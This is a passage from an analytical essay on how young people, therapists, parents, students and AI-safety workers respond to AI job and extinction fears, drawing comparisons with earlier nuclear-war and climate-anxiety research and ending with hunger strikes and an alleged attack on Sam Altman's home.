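Some American college students say they have already changed their major because of AI's potential impact. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 students between 2 and 31 October 2025, and 16% said they had done so, according to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* (2026). Among bachelor's degree students, 13% had changed and 42% had given the idea at least a fair amount of thought. Among students on shorter associate degrees, the figures were 19% and 56%.

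Men were more likely than women to have changed subject (21% against 12%), although in most surveys women are slightly more worried about AI. One reason may be that men are overrepresented in technology courses. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that technology students were the most likely to consider a change.

Politis' *AI Anxiety Is Pushing College Students to Change Their Majors* reports a higher figure from a poll by the company Superhuman, in which 22% of students had changed their subject or specialism. But the question was about worries over the job market in general, so the figure includes students who changed for reasons other than AI.

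Both figures depend on students' own explanations. Many students change subject regardless of AI, and someone who was struggling with programming may find it easier to say that AI made the degree worthless. Gallup also recruited from a panel that people choose to join, and its respondents were as old as 59. University enrolment records would better show how many students moved and where they went. It is also impossible to say whether changing was good preparation without knowing the new subject, because a move from accounting to nursing may improve a student's prospects while a move from programming to graphic design may worsen them.

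About one student in seven said that preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on the job market. These figures come from Gallup surveys about study and work, which don't show whether young people have changed their plans to save, marry or have children.

### Why young people's feelings changed

Hrynowski suspects that AI's effect on entry-level work explains the rising anger. He told Axios that someone in mid-career may be playing around with AI without feeling threatened by it. The difference between teenagers and people in their twenties fits his explanation, because the older group is the one applying for jobs. CBS News found in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

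The job market did worsen over the period. By the end of 2025, only 28% of American workers told Gallup it was a good time to find a quality job, down from just under half in late 2024 and nearly 70% in mid-2022, according to Mahoning Matters. Young people were especially pessimistic. Fox 32 Chicago's *Young Americans stand out for job market pessimism, data shows* (2026) describes a Gallup telephone survey from June and July 2025 in which people aged 55 and over were still optimistic.

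The timing only partly fits this explanation, though. Workers' confidence fell by around 20 points between mid-2022 and late 2024, yet young adults' concern about AI did not rise between the summers of 2023 and 2024. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell while the job market was getting worse. A weak job market could explain the pattern only if concern depends on the supply of first jobs, or if young people began in 2025 to blame AI for the shortage. Concern about AI may also lower confidence in the job market, since someone who believes AI will replace her has reason to call it a bad time to look for work.

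Heavy use of AI is a poor explanation for young people's negative feelings about it. Half of Generation Z used AI at least weekly in both years, but excitement fell by 14 points. About two-thirds of both teenagers and adults under 30 use chatbots, yet the teenagers are much more positive. Pew also found that chatbot use rose between 2024 and 2026 among both adults under 30 (55% to 66%) and people aged 50 to 64 (25% to 42%), while concern rose in the younger group and fell in the older one.

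People who dislike AI avoid it, so the much better mood of daily users doesn't show that using AI makes people happier about it. Hrynowski told Walsh that schools and workplaces were adopting AI faster than young people were, so a student may feel she has to learn a tool that makes her nervous or angry. In February 2026, 66% of under-30s had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 52% of people aged 30 to 49 and 20% of those over 64. These surveys can't separate the effect of hearing about AI from the effect of being young.

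A generally lower mood may also make young people more inclined to dislike AI, but it doesn't easily explain why feelings about AI changed sharply within a year, or why only anger rose while anxiety stayed level. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), only 47% of Americans under 35 had a positive or neutral view of capitalism. According to Zeale, Gallup found that 49% of American workers were struggling in their lives in 2025 and 46% were thriving, whereas more than half had been thriving in 2022 and 2023. But Gallup described that decline as gradual, and a general slump should have made young people more anxious about AI as well as angrier.

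Low mood is harder to separate from the labour market, because failing to find work makes people unhappy about many things. Repeated interviews with the same young people about AI, their job search and their lives in general could show which answers changed first. Surveys from countries with better prospects for school-leavers would also help, but nearly all the figures here describe Americans. One exception is a European Commission survey, mentioned in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), which found that fear of losing work to AI was most common among workers who were younger, poorer or less educated. This fear may therefore have as much to do with insecure work as with age.

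## How earlier generations of young people lived with nuclear and climate predictions

Researchers have asked young people about nuclear war since the early 1960s and about climate change for well over a decade. In both cases, young people heard that the world they were growing up in might not last. Pollsters have rarely asked young people how they feel about extinction from AI.

### Children and the bomb

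Escalona (1964), in *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, described what 311 New York children aged 10 to 17 expected of the future. Between the summer of 1962 and February 1963, the psychologist and her colleagues asked them questions such as how the world might be different in about ten years. The questions never mentioned war, but 70% of the children brought up war or peace, and one wrote only "We be dead." Many also described robots and trips to the moon.

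All of the upper-middle-class children raised the subject, compared with 39% of those from the poorest groups (excluding a small, very pessimistic group from Harlem). Escalona thought poorer children worried less about remote dangers because they were already worried about poverty, school grades and gangs. Her 70% includes children who hoped for peace, and some children answered around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, so it isn't a rate of nuclear anxiety.

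In the same period, Milton Schwebel surveyed more than 3,000 students, from eight-year-olds to first-year college students, according to *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986). He asked them directly whether they thought there would be a war, whether they cared and why, and what they thought of fallout shelters. Nearly half expected a war in their lifetime. Those who knew more about nuclear weapons were more afraid, but also more optimistic about peace.

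Few researchers returned to the subject until the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three American cities between 1978 and 1980. They asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, when the students first became aware of the threat and how it had affected them. In *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, Beardslee (1986) recalls that most students were concerned about at least some aspect of the threat and that a number were afraid. They had learned about it mainly from the media and at school, and were fairly alone with their fears. Some were also angry, and one said the threat had shown "how stupid some adults can be".

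The best American figures come from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of more than 16,000 high school seniors from about 130 schools, which asked how often they worried about various national problems. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% in 1976 to 31.2% in 1982, and girls' worry rose similarly. By 1982, more than a third of both boys and girls agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetime. Yet most seniors that year also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. Some may have agreed with both statements, so expecting annihilation didn't necessarily mean having given up hope.

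In February 1983, Solantaus and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 6,851 people in Finland aged 12 to 18. Most of it was about health and daily life, but it included a question about their three greatest hopes and fears. War was the most common fear at every age, although Finland was neutral and had no nuclear weapons. Schell reports that 79% of 12-year-olds, the most fearful age group, and 48% of 18-year-olds named war, so the figure for the whole sample must have been lower than the 81% Beardslee reports. Beardslee may have confused it with the survey's response rate, which was also 81%.

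Eric Chivian and colleagues took an American questionnaire to two Soviet youth camps in 1983, where 293 children rated how much various problems disturbed them. Nuclear war disturbed nearly all of them. Three-quarters felt positive about the chance of preventing it, compared with a quarter of the American students. But one camp was for children selected for their achievements. Virtually all the children had also taken part in official peace education, so some of their optimism may have been what they had learned to say.

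### Leading questions and unrepresentative samples

Beardslee admitted that he and Mack had not sampled systematically, and that students could tell what the investigators were interested in from a questionnaire solely about nuclear matters. Mack was less cautious. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* quotes him as writing that studies had demonstrated a "significantly adverse impact" on young people's emotional lives, and cites the critics Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn against him. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* blamed the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals for causing the fear that campaigners cited as evidence, because they had used the prospect of a holocaust to win support. The critics were right that Mack's claim went beyond the data. Beardslee conceded in 1986 that no study had shown that the threat caused serious psychological illness, and that no large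 study had tried to.

After long interviews with children, the psychiatrist Robert Coles argued that almost the only ones deeply concerned about the nuclear threat were those with affluent parents in the anti-nuclear movement. He did not explain how he had chosen the children. Larger surveys contradict him. In Monitoring the Future, school leavers who weren't planning to attend college were more pessimistic than those who were, and 46% of black students expected annihilation, compared with 34% of white students. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, based on 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, also reports similar answers across economic backgrounds. Coles may have noticed, as Escalona did, that poorer children raise the subject less often on their own.

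In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor asked 913 Californian students to name their three greatest worries in their own words. They then gave the students a list of 20 ordinary teenage worries in which they had hidden nuclear war, to reduce the effect of leading questions. A team in Toronto later used a similar method.

| Survey | Open question | Prompted question |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1983 | 9% named war among their three greatest worries | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
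| Toronto, 1984 | 51% named war among their three greatest worries | 63% called nuclear war a very important worry |

Reported worry was lower in both places when the question was open, but the drop was far larger in California. In Chicago, about a fifth of 356 students mentioned nuclear issues when researchers asked them about problems facing the world. Nuclear war ranked third on the list, behind a parent's death and bad grades, and a 14-year-old can fear it without thinking of it when a stranger asks what is on her mind. The low Californian figure therefore doesn't mean that the other students were lying when they ticked the box. Only a few of the American teenagers who expected AI to be bad for society described it as a threat in their own words, but a question that named extinction would probably produce a much higher figure there too.

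### Poor mental health or political engagement?

Students who worried about nuclear war were often doing well. In California, the most worried scored higher on self-esteem and adjustment, talked to their parents about nuclear war more often, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In Toronto, about 8% of students felt fear or anxiety almost every day, and they thought more about their future and felt more able to influence politics than the rest. The students who said they had no fear expressed the most helplessness. One explanation is that young people who follow politics learn more about the danger and feel more able to act. Schell suggests another, that frightened students reassure themselves by believing they have some control.

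Researchers on Monitoring the Future found that the term "nuclear anxiety" had covered two different states of mind. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* describes separate measures of concern and despair, which were hardly correlated. Students with high concern tended to be interested in government, to believe they could influence it and to care about other social issues. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so the measure did not simply identify peace campaigners. Students with high despair tended to have low self-esteem, feel alienated from politics and show signs of poor mental health. A survey that asks only whether young people are anxious about a catastrophe would not distinguish between the two groups.

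Most of these studies questioned students only once, but Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues followed 626 Finnish adolescents for five years in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004). The adolescents were nearly 17 on average when they first answered questions, in the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Of those who had feared nuclear war at least weekly in the previous month, 42% later scored high on a questionnaire that screens for anxiety, depression and similar problems, compared with 24% of those who had not feared it at all. After adjusting for general anxiety and other risk factors, the researchers still found that the weekly group had about twice the odds of a high score.

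This is the strongest evidence linking frequent fear of a catastrophe to later mental health problems, but the title overstates the evidence that the fear causes them. Poikolainen and colleagues write that the fear might instead be a sign of an existing vulnerability. They excluded people who had already used mental health services, but gave the screening questionnaire only at the end, so some of the frightened teenagers may have been unwell from the start. General anxiety also predicted a high score on the questionnaire better than fear of nuclear war did.

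Schell tested whether teaching children about the danger of nuclear war makes them more anxious. She questioned 199 seventh-grade pupils near Vancouver before and after some of them took a new course about peace and nuclear weapons. Those who took it became marginally more anxious, but their belief that they could help prevent a war rose significantly. A similar course for university students produced no significant changes. The seventh-grade result suggests that teachers can inform children about a grave danger without making them feel helpless, though the children may become a little more anxious and may overestimate their ability to help prevent it.

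### How nuclear worry faded

Worry about nuclear war fell in the second half of the 1980s. Robert Schatz and Susan Fiske reviewed surveys from several countries in a 1992 article subtitled *The Rise and Fall of Concern in the Eighties*. *From Activism to Apathy* traces an earlier decline, when American fear of the bomb faded after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both times, the superpowers had begun to reach agreements but still had enough weapons to destroy each other.

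Young Americans had learned to live with the danger of nuclear war even before the agreements of the late 1980s. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* examined answers to the yearly Monitoring the Future survey and found that students tended not to become fatalistic. They came to see nuclear war as a problem that wasn't imminent, which allowed them to plan their lives but gave them little reason to press for different policies. In a 1984 Gallup poll, taken shortly after the television film *The Day After* had shown a nuclear attack on Kansas, half of teenagers said the possibility of war had some influence on how they planned for the future, and a quarter described the influence as serious.

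The fear returned when the news got worse. Poikolainen et al. (1998), in *Increasing fear of nuclear war among adolescents*, found that Finnish adolescents thought about nuclear war more often in the two days before fighting began in the Gulf War than they had in December. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine had a similar effect. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports that nearly half of the Czech university students surveyed were concerned about a nuclear accident, and nearly a quarter had begun preparing for one, for instance by finding the nearest shelter or storing food. Students who feared nuclear war also scored higher for depression and anxiety. Fear and useful preparation can evidently occur together, but a one-off survey can't show whether the most frightened students were the ones who prepared.

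### Climate distress and government failure

Many young people worried little about climate change in the 2000s. In a Swedish survey from 2009, 70% of the children and 38% of the adolescents said they worried little or not at all, according to *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents*. The best-known survey since then found much more worry. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. According to *Hope and Fear*, an article on young Californians, 59% of those surveyed were very or extremely worried, 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, 75% found the future frightening, and 39% were hesitant to have children because of climate change.

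Eric Lewandowski and colleagues found similar figures in a 2023 survey of young Americans, published in 2024, in which 85% were worried and 38% said their feelings interfered with everyday activities such as concentrating at school. These shares are too large to represent illness. A student who sometimes loses an hour's work after reading about wildfires and a student who has stopped sleeping can both truthfully say that their feelings affect their daily lives. Researchers also haven't agreed on what they are measuring. According to *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a 2026 review, they use "climate anxiety", "worry" and "distress" inconsistently, and the terms overlap.

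Hickman and colleagues also asked about governments, and nearly two-thirds of respondents believed that theirs had failed to protect them, as *Children's Coping in Disasters* reports. Those who thought the official response inadequate, and felt betrayed by it, were more distressed, according to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*. A failing government might cause distress by increasing the danger and by making a young person's own efforts look pointless, since a teenager who gives up flying can't close a coal-fired power station. But unhappy people may also judge their governments more harshly, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Professionals interviewed for *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of mental health services, likewise linked young people's hopelessness to mistrust of government and to feeling that nobody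 listens.

Newer studies have followed the same young people over time. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* found moderate distress that hardly changed in a year, with an average score of 18.8 at the start and 18.2 at the end. The participants felt "concerned" most strongly and "depressed" least. More than 70% did not believe their actions were making a difference. Some participants may still have got much better or much worse, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

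A longitudinal study of more than 3,000 Helsinki pupils aged 11 to 15 identified four groups that differed in how they responded to climate change. The University of Helsinki's *Four groups of adolescents experiencing climate distress identified in longitudinal study* reports that a young person can be strongly distressed about climate change and also deny that it exists. A pupil might tell herself that climate change isn't real because the thought of it upsets her so much. If so, adults who mistake a teenager's denial for indifference may be misjudging her.

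### Two kinds of hope

The Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala found that whether hope makes young people act on climate change or merely makes them comfortable depends on where the hope comes from. *Constructive hope* accepts that the problem is serious, as when a pupil says "more countries are building wind farms, and my vote can speed that up." NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* describes three sources of constructive hope: seeing the situation more positively, trusting technology and environmental organisations, and believing that ordinary people's actions matter. *Hope based on denial* comes from thinking that the problem is small or unreal, as when a pupil says "scientists always exaggerate."

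Ojala surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults about these two kinds of hope and about how much energy they saved at home. Those with more constructive hope saved more energy, even after she controlled for values, knowledge, gender and social influences. Those with more denial-based hope saved less, but after she controlled for the other influences, this link held only among the teenagers. Saving energy at home, for example by switching off lights, is a modest action. The surveys also don't prove that hope came first, because young people who already save energy may become more hopeful from doing something.

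Her later study, *Hope in the Face of Climate Change*, found that Swedish high-school students with constructive hope tended to say that their teachers respected negative emotions and talked about solutions. Students with denial-based hope more often described teachers who were pessimistic and didn't take their feelings seriously. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict this if gloomy lessons frightened pupils without giving them anything to do. But the denial may also come first, because a pupil who thinks climate change is a hoax may find any honest lesson on it too gloomy.

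Worry can also lead to action. *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study in which worried adolescents had lower well-being but did more for the environment, partly because they coped by looking for ways to tackle the problem. But acting doesn't reliably make them feel better. Interviews for *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change* suggest that self-described activists had more symptoms of anxiety. In the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, the researcher Veijonaho explains that acting can make adolescents more aware of how large the problem is, and that some take too much personal responsibility for something no individual can solve. Adults who encourage frightened teenagers to act should therefore suggest things they can do with other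 people.

### How AI differs

A teenager in 1983 could name the two governments that held most of the world's nuclear weapons, and could see whether they were negotiating. Climate change comes from billions of people burning fuel, though governments can limit it. A few companies build the most capable AI systems, so governments have an obvious place to start regulating. But people who fear a loss of control think that eventually nobody might be in charge. If the climate surveys are a guide, distress about AI will be greatest among young people who believe governments have failed to control it.

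AI also differs in who gives the warning. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb campaigned against it, but governments with nuclear weapons usually presented them as protection. With AI, as Nair notes in the Hindustan Times, well-known founders have raised concerns and suggested slowing down. A student can't easily dismiss these founders as ignorant, but she may well ask why they keep building AI. This may be one reason young Americans have become angrier about AI without becoming more anxious, although Gallup did not ask whom they were angry with.

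Unlike nuclear weapons, fossil fuels bring daily benefits, and some of the children interviewed about climate change felt guilty for not doing enough. A student who relies on a chatbot and fears its successors may feel the same guilt, or may decide from the chatbot's everyday mistakes that the danger is exaggerated. In Gallup's surveys, daily users of AI are much more hopeful about it than non-users, but the question doesn't distinguish constructive hope from hope based on denial.

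Forecasts about AI also come with dates, whereas nuclear war seemed possible at any time. One Boston teenager described the feeling that "at any minute there goes the bomb". Climate change happens over decades, and people can already see some of its effects. Amodei's forecast of mass job losses within one to five years covers the period in which today's students will look for their first jobs, so they can't put the danger out of mind as easily as the school leavers who decided that nuclear war wasn't imminent. If the date passes without much harm, they may stop worrying even if the risk remains. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* concludes that stressing how soon a war might come could influence the public more than stressing how terrible it would be. Campaigners who apply this to AI should consider the Finnish researchers' warning that a sudden rise in distress may leave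 adolescents unable to act.

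## Reports from therapists, families, students, researchers and activists

Polls about AI rarely show whether anyone lost sleep, left university or stopped saving, but accounts from individuals can. A single honest account proves that a response exists, and a detailed one shows what it feels like and what the person did next. Even many accounts can't show how common the response is, because journalists look for people with something striking to say and have little reason to report on someone who read the same warnings and carried on as usual.

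Rachel Wood, a therapist who teaches colleagues about the psychological effects of technology, asked a group of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI. About half said yes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, a translation of a New York Times article from October 2026. That figure counts therapists, and the share of clients with such worries could be much smaller. If 20 therapists saw 30 clients each, and ten of them had one worried client apiece, half the therapists would say yes, but only 10 of the 600 clients, fewer than 2%, would be worried. Therapists who attend a workshop on AI may also be more likely than others to have clients who mention it.

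### What clients bring to therapy

At the start of 2026, therapists mostly described fears about work. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a summary of a CNBC report, quotes Emma Kobil, a trauma counsellor in Denver, who said some of her clients had lost jobs to AI and felt shock, disbelief and fear because nobody needed their skills any more. Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist in New York, said he most often heard a fear of becoming useless, and that people had begun to doubt their own judgment and choices.

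After the warnings of September 2026, therapists also described fears about humanity's future. Candice Thompson, who practises in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times that she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. Most of her clients are high achievers in the technology industry, so they hear more about AI than most people. She has practised for a little over 17 years, so she did not treat anyone during the nuclear fears of the early 1980s. The change in what therapists report may be partly real, but CNBC was writing about employees and the New York Times about dread, and each would have looked for therapists who could speak about its subject.

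Jenny and Justin Matthews, the married therapists who spoke to CBS News, had both seen more clients with anxiety about AI. This anxiety can cause trouble breathing or a tight chest in some people. The most detailed case in the New York Times article is that of a 32-year-old mother of three from New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. She feels that if she keeps thinking about a danger, she will somehow be safe from it. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe that keeps pricking her while she does other things.

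Her case shows how a prediction can worsen a disorder that someone already has, but not how it affects a person without one. The fake sexual pictures upset her too, so her case doesn't isolate the effect of fearing extinction.

Some clients describe grief. Wood's clients mourn a change that they think is irreversible, and ask what value they still add at work. Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, sees software engineers who now ask AI to write their code and miss what used to be the most interesting part of the job. Their loss has already happened, so telling them to wait and see would be useless. Sun also has clients who are very enthusiastic about AI, but people seldom go to therapy to talk about enthusiasm.

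An article by the therapy company Thriveworks, published by Boston 25 News, cites a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* of more than 20,000 American adults, in which those who used AI more had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. This and Gallup's finding that young daily users are the least anxious about AI can both be true, since a lonely man who likes talking to a chatbot every night may still be depressed. Gallup asked how AI made people feel, while the study recorded symptoms whatever their cause.

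### The advice, and how well anyone has tested it

The Matthewses suggest a grounding exercise called 5-4-3-2-1 for people whose anxiety becomes physical. The person names five things she can see, four she can feel, three she can hear, two she can smell and one she can taste, which draws her attention back to the room. The exercise may calm her for the moment without changing what she believes about AI. Justin Matthews advises people not to research AI out of fear, though he encourages those who simply want to understand it. Sun asks clients what they would never hand over to AI, so that they think about what matters to them. Kobil wants people who have lost a job to feel the loss before they make plans. Another therapist told CNBC that people should stop looking for a career that is certain to be safe, because perhaps nobody knows yet which careers are safe.

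Therapists who treat anticipatory anxiety don't usually try to prove that the feared event won't happen. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard talking treatment for anxiety, a therapist might work through a client's worry about AI as follows:

1. The client writes down her worries and separates those she can do something about ("should I learn a second skill?") from those she can't settle ("will my children grow up?").
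2. She chooses a step for the first kind and takes it.
3. She practises leaving the second kind unanswered, for example by putting off a search for new forecasts until the next day.
4. She finds that the distress fades even though she did not check.

The third step matters most for someone like the mother in New Hampshire, because checking and brooding bring brief relief, which makes them harder to stop. Her therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things are outside her control. This approach suits fears about AI better than reassurance, since no therapist can honestly promise a client that the experts who signed the extinction statement are wrong.

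Many trials support cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety, but the therapists in these reports cite no trial with people who fear AI. They rely on their own experience and on methods that work for other worries. That is a reasonable way to treat a patient who needs help now, though a fear that prominent scientists share may respond differently from a fear of lifts. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians about patients who turn to chatbots for emotional support, not about patients who fear AI.

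Jenny Matthews tells clients to put their energy into what they can control "until we have more concrete, undeniable information". This is sound advice about sleep, but a legislator who followed it would be waiting for certainty that, as Copple argued, often comes too late. The mother in New Hampshire accepts that worrying achieves nothing, but still uses an app called 5 Calls to ask her elected representatives for stronger safeguards on AI.

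### Parents after the September warnings

Molly Kinder had just dropped her four-year-old off at school in Washington when she read on her phone that people inside the AI industry were warning of human extinction. She stopped walking a block away. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs and knew the arguments well, but she told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother". *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports that she cleared her morning to write about her fear on X. She said that nothing outside her control had truly frightened her before.

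Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia with a three-year-old son, described her worry about AI as a constant low noise at the back of her mind. She felt a small number of companies were holding everyone hostage. She decided to concentrate on her son, who sings to her, and said she has to believe her family has a future. A parent in an online forum was more distressed, and wrote that they were questioning reality and felt guilty for having brought a child into the world.

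A therapist and mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI US. She showed congressional staff a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter, asked what they were doing about the threat, and cried at the end of every meeting. She was clearly very distressed, yet she did more than most calm people do. She told Shammas that she hoped someone could stop the development of dangerous AI but feared that nobody would. Witte's model would not predict that someone so frightened would act without much confidence of success. One exception doesn't refute a claim about averages, but it is a reason not to assume that dread always paralyses people.

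Other parents reject that priority. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, wants to concentrate on current harms, such as damage to children's education and mental health, which she thinks will also protect later generations. The two groups may support some of the same laws. A rule requiring companies to test products before release could address the concerns of both Scelfo and the mother from North Carolina, although a test for addictive design won't detect a system that escapes control.

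In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) argue that a 10-year-old can't tell a dispute within an industry from an announcement that the world is ending. They advise adults to ask, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", and to respond to the child's answer rather than the headline, because the fear is often smaller and more specific. A child who has heard that "AI will kill us" may want to know whether the tablet in her classroom is dangerous, and a teacher can answer that truthfully in a minute.

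Bernard and McNall also warn that a child who is told "Don't worry about it" learns not to bring that adult the next worry. Ojala's findings about dismissive teachers in Sweden give this some support. But they offer no evidence for their claim that hidden anxiety "grows exponentially". McNall founded a company that supplies schools with emotional-learning programmes, so she has an interest in schools treating the problem as urgent.

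### Leaving university, saving less, having children

A few students have left university because they took seriously forecasts that transformative AI could arrive soon. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Alice Blair, who had started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, took permanent leave because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems from deceiving their users.

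Both students moved to jobs addressing the danger they feared, an option Beardslee's frightened teenagers hardly had in the 1980s. If the forecasts are wrong, they will have lost a degree, or at least some years, but gained work experience in a growing field. A student who drops out for the same reason without a job lined up takes a much bigger risk. A reporter noticed these two cases partly because both students joined well-known organisations, so the cases may give too favourable a picture of students who leave.

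Giving up saving for retirement is harder to defend as preparation. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he no longer saves for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around by then. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expressed similar doubts. Not saving makes sense for someone who is nearly certain of extinction, but it is a poor decision for someone who puts the chance at 20%, because she will probably grow old without savings. She might also need the money before retirement, since many forecasts in which humanity survives involve mass unemployment.

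David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 extinction statement, told CNN that he has no children partly because of what could happen if people lose control of AI. Others are still deciding whether to have children. In the December 2026 podcast *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira discussed the decision with two Hollywood producers who had lost their jobs early in the AI boom. One said she expected AI to kill people but not to wipe out humanity, and the other said they were scared of a catastrophe. The producers had turned down sponsorship from AI companies even though they were short of money. People usually give several reasons for not having children, and an interview can't establish whether Krueger or anyone else would have chosen differently without AI.

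Some people respond by stockpiling supplies. Oliver, in *Wait, Wait, Don't Tell Me*, a half-joking column from October 2026, plans to keep her petrol tank half full and store water, food, cash, batteries and wound dressings, because she imagines waking up to find the power grid and the banks down. She plans to do this quietly so that her family won't think she is overreacting. The supplies wouldn't help against extinction, but they would be useful in an AI-assisted attack on the grid or in an ice storm. She says she made a first-aid kit on a camping holiday when she was six, so her fear of AI may have given her another reason for a habit she already had.

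### How people who work on AI risk cope

Yoshua Bengio told the columnist Stephen Witt in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping when he thought about the future. He was particularly worried that an AI might design a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity, according to Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, which quotes Witt's essay. Two years later Bengio wrote his hopeful foreword to the safety report, so severe worry needn't stop someone from continuing to work on the problem.

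People in the field have written about coping for years, mostly on the forum LessWrong and on personal blogs. Chris Scammell and the pseudonymous DivineMango collected many of these texts, along with practical resources, in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. "Alignment" is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

The writers differ over how to handle the feeling. Soares argued in an older essay series, *Replacing Guilt*, that guilt is a poor motivator and that people who rely on it wear themselves out. He also advised readers not to let their mood follow the state of the world. Someone who believes that humanity is in great danger gains nothing by being grim in everyday life, and may work less well as a result. Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) recommends that people base their peace of mind on how they act, which they can control, rather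 than on whether humanity survives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took a bleaker approach in a 2022 post about "death with dignity". He treated survival as very unlikely and proposed judging a project by how much it improves the odds, counting each doubling as one unit. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. This lets a researcher who expects to fail still achieve something, and gives them a version of the efficacy that Witte thought frightened people need. But the scale also makes a tiny improvement look as valuable as one ten times larger, and a reader who notices only the title may conclude that nothing can be done.

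All three approaches separate effort from the expected result, much as the therapists separate worry from action. They probably suit people who work on the danger professionally better than they suit a nurse or a schoolteacher, who may do her best and still have almost no influence over AI. They also come from people who kept going and wanted to write about it. Someone who burned out and left the field is much less likely to have published an essay on how to be okay.

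People who already believe in a danger may also feel relieved to learn that others believe in it, since this raises the chance that somebody will act. The news that frightened Kinder on her way home cheered up Krueger, who has worried about extinction for more than 15 years. He told CNN that he felt more optimistic than at any time he could remember in those years, because people outside the industry had finally begun to talk about the threat.

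### Hunger strikes and the attack on Altman's home

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter refused food outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also refused food outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt work on the most advanced models if the other large companies agreed to do so. This demand was modest, because the promise would have bound DeepMind only if its competitors made it too. The strikers put only their own health at risk, and Trazzi stopped after about a week to protect his. Neither company halted its work.

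The authorities allege that at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco house and set an outer gate alight. Less than an hour later, they allege, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

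KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the suspect faces state charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison.

The best available evidence of his alleged motive is the federal complaint, which states that officers found a document on him that opposed AI and AI company executives, discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a passage in which the writer says that if he is going to urge others to kill, he must lead by example.

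His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, said that he had been publicly calling for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and that he acted in a mental health crisis and not from any wish to harm. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and that the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. In Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026), Ward calls the case essentially a property crime and accuses prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. An FBI official called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", which does not completely contradict Ward's account, because a person in a crisis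 can still plan.

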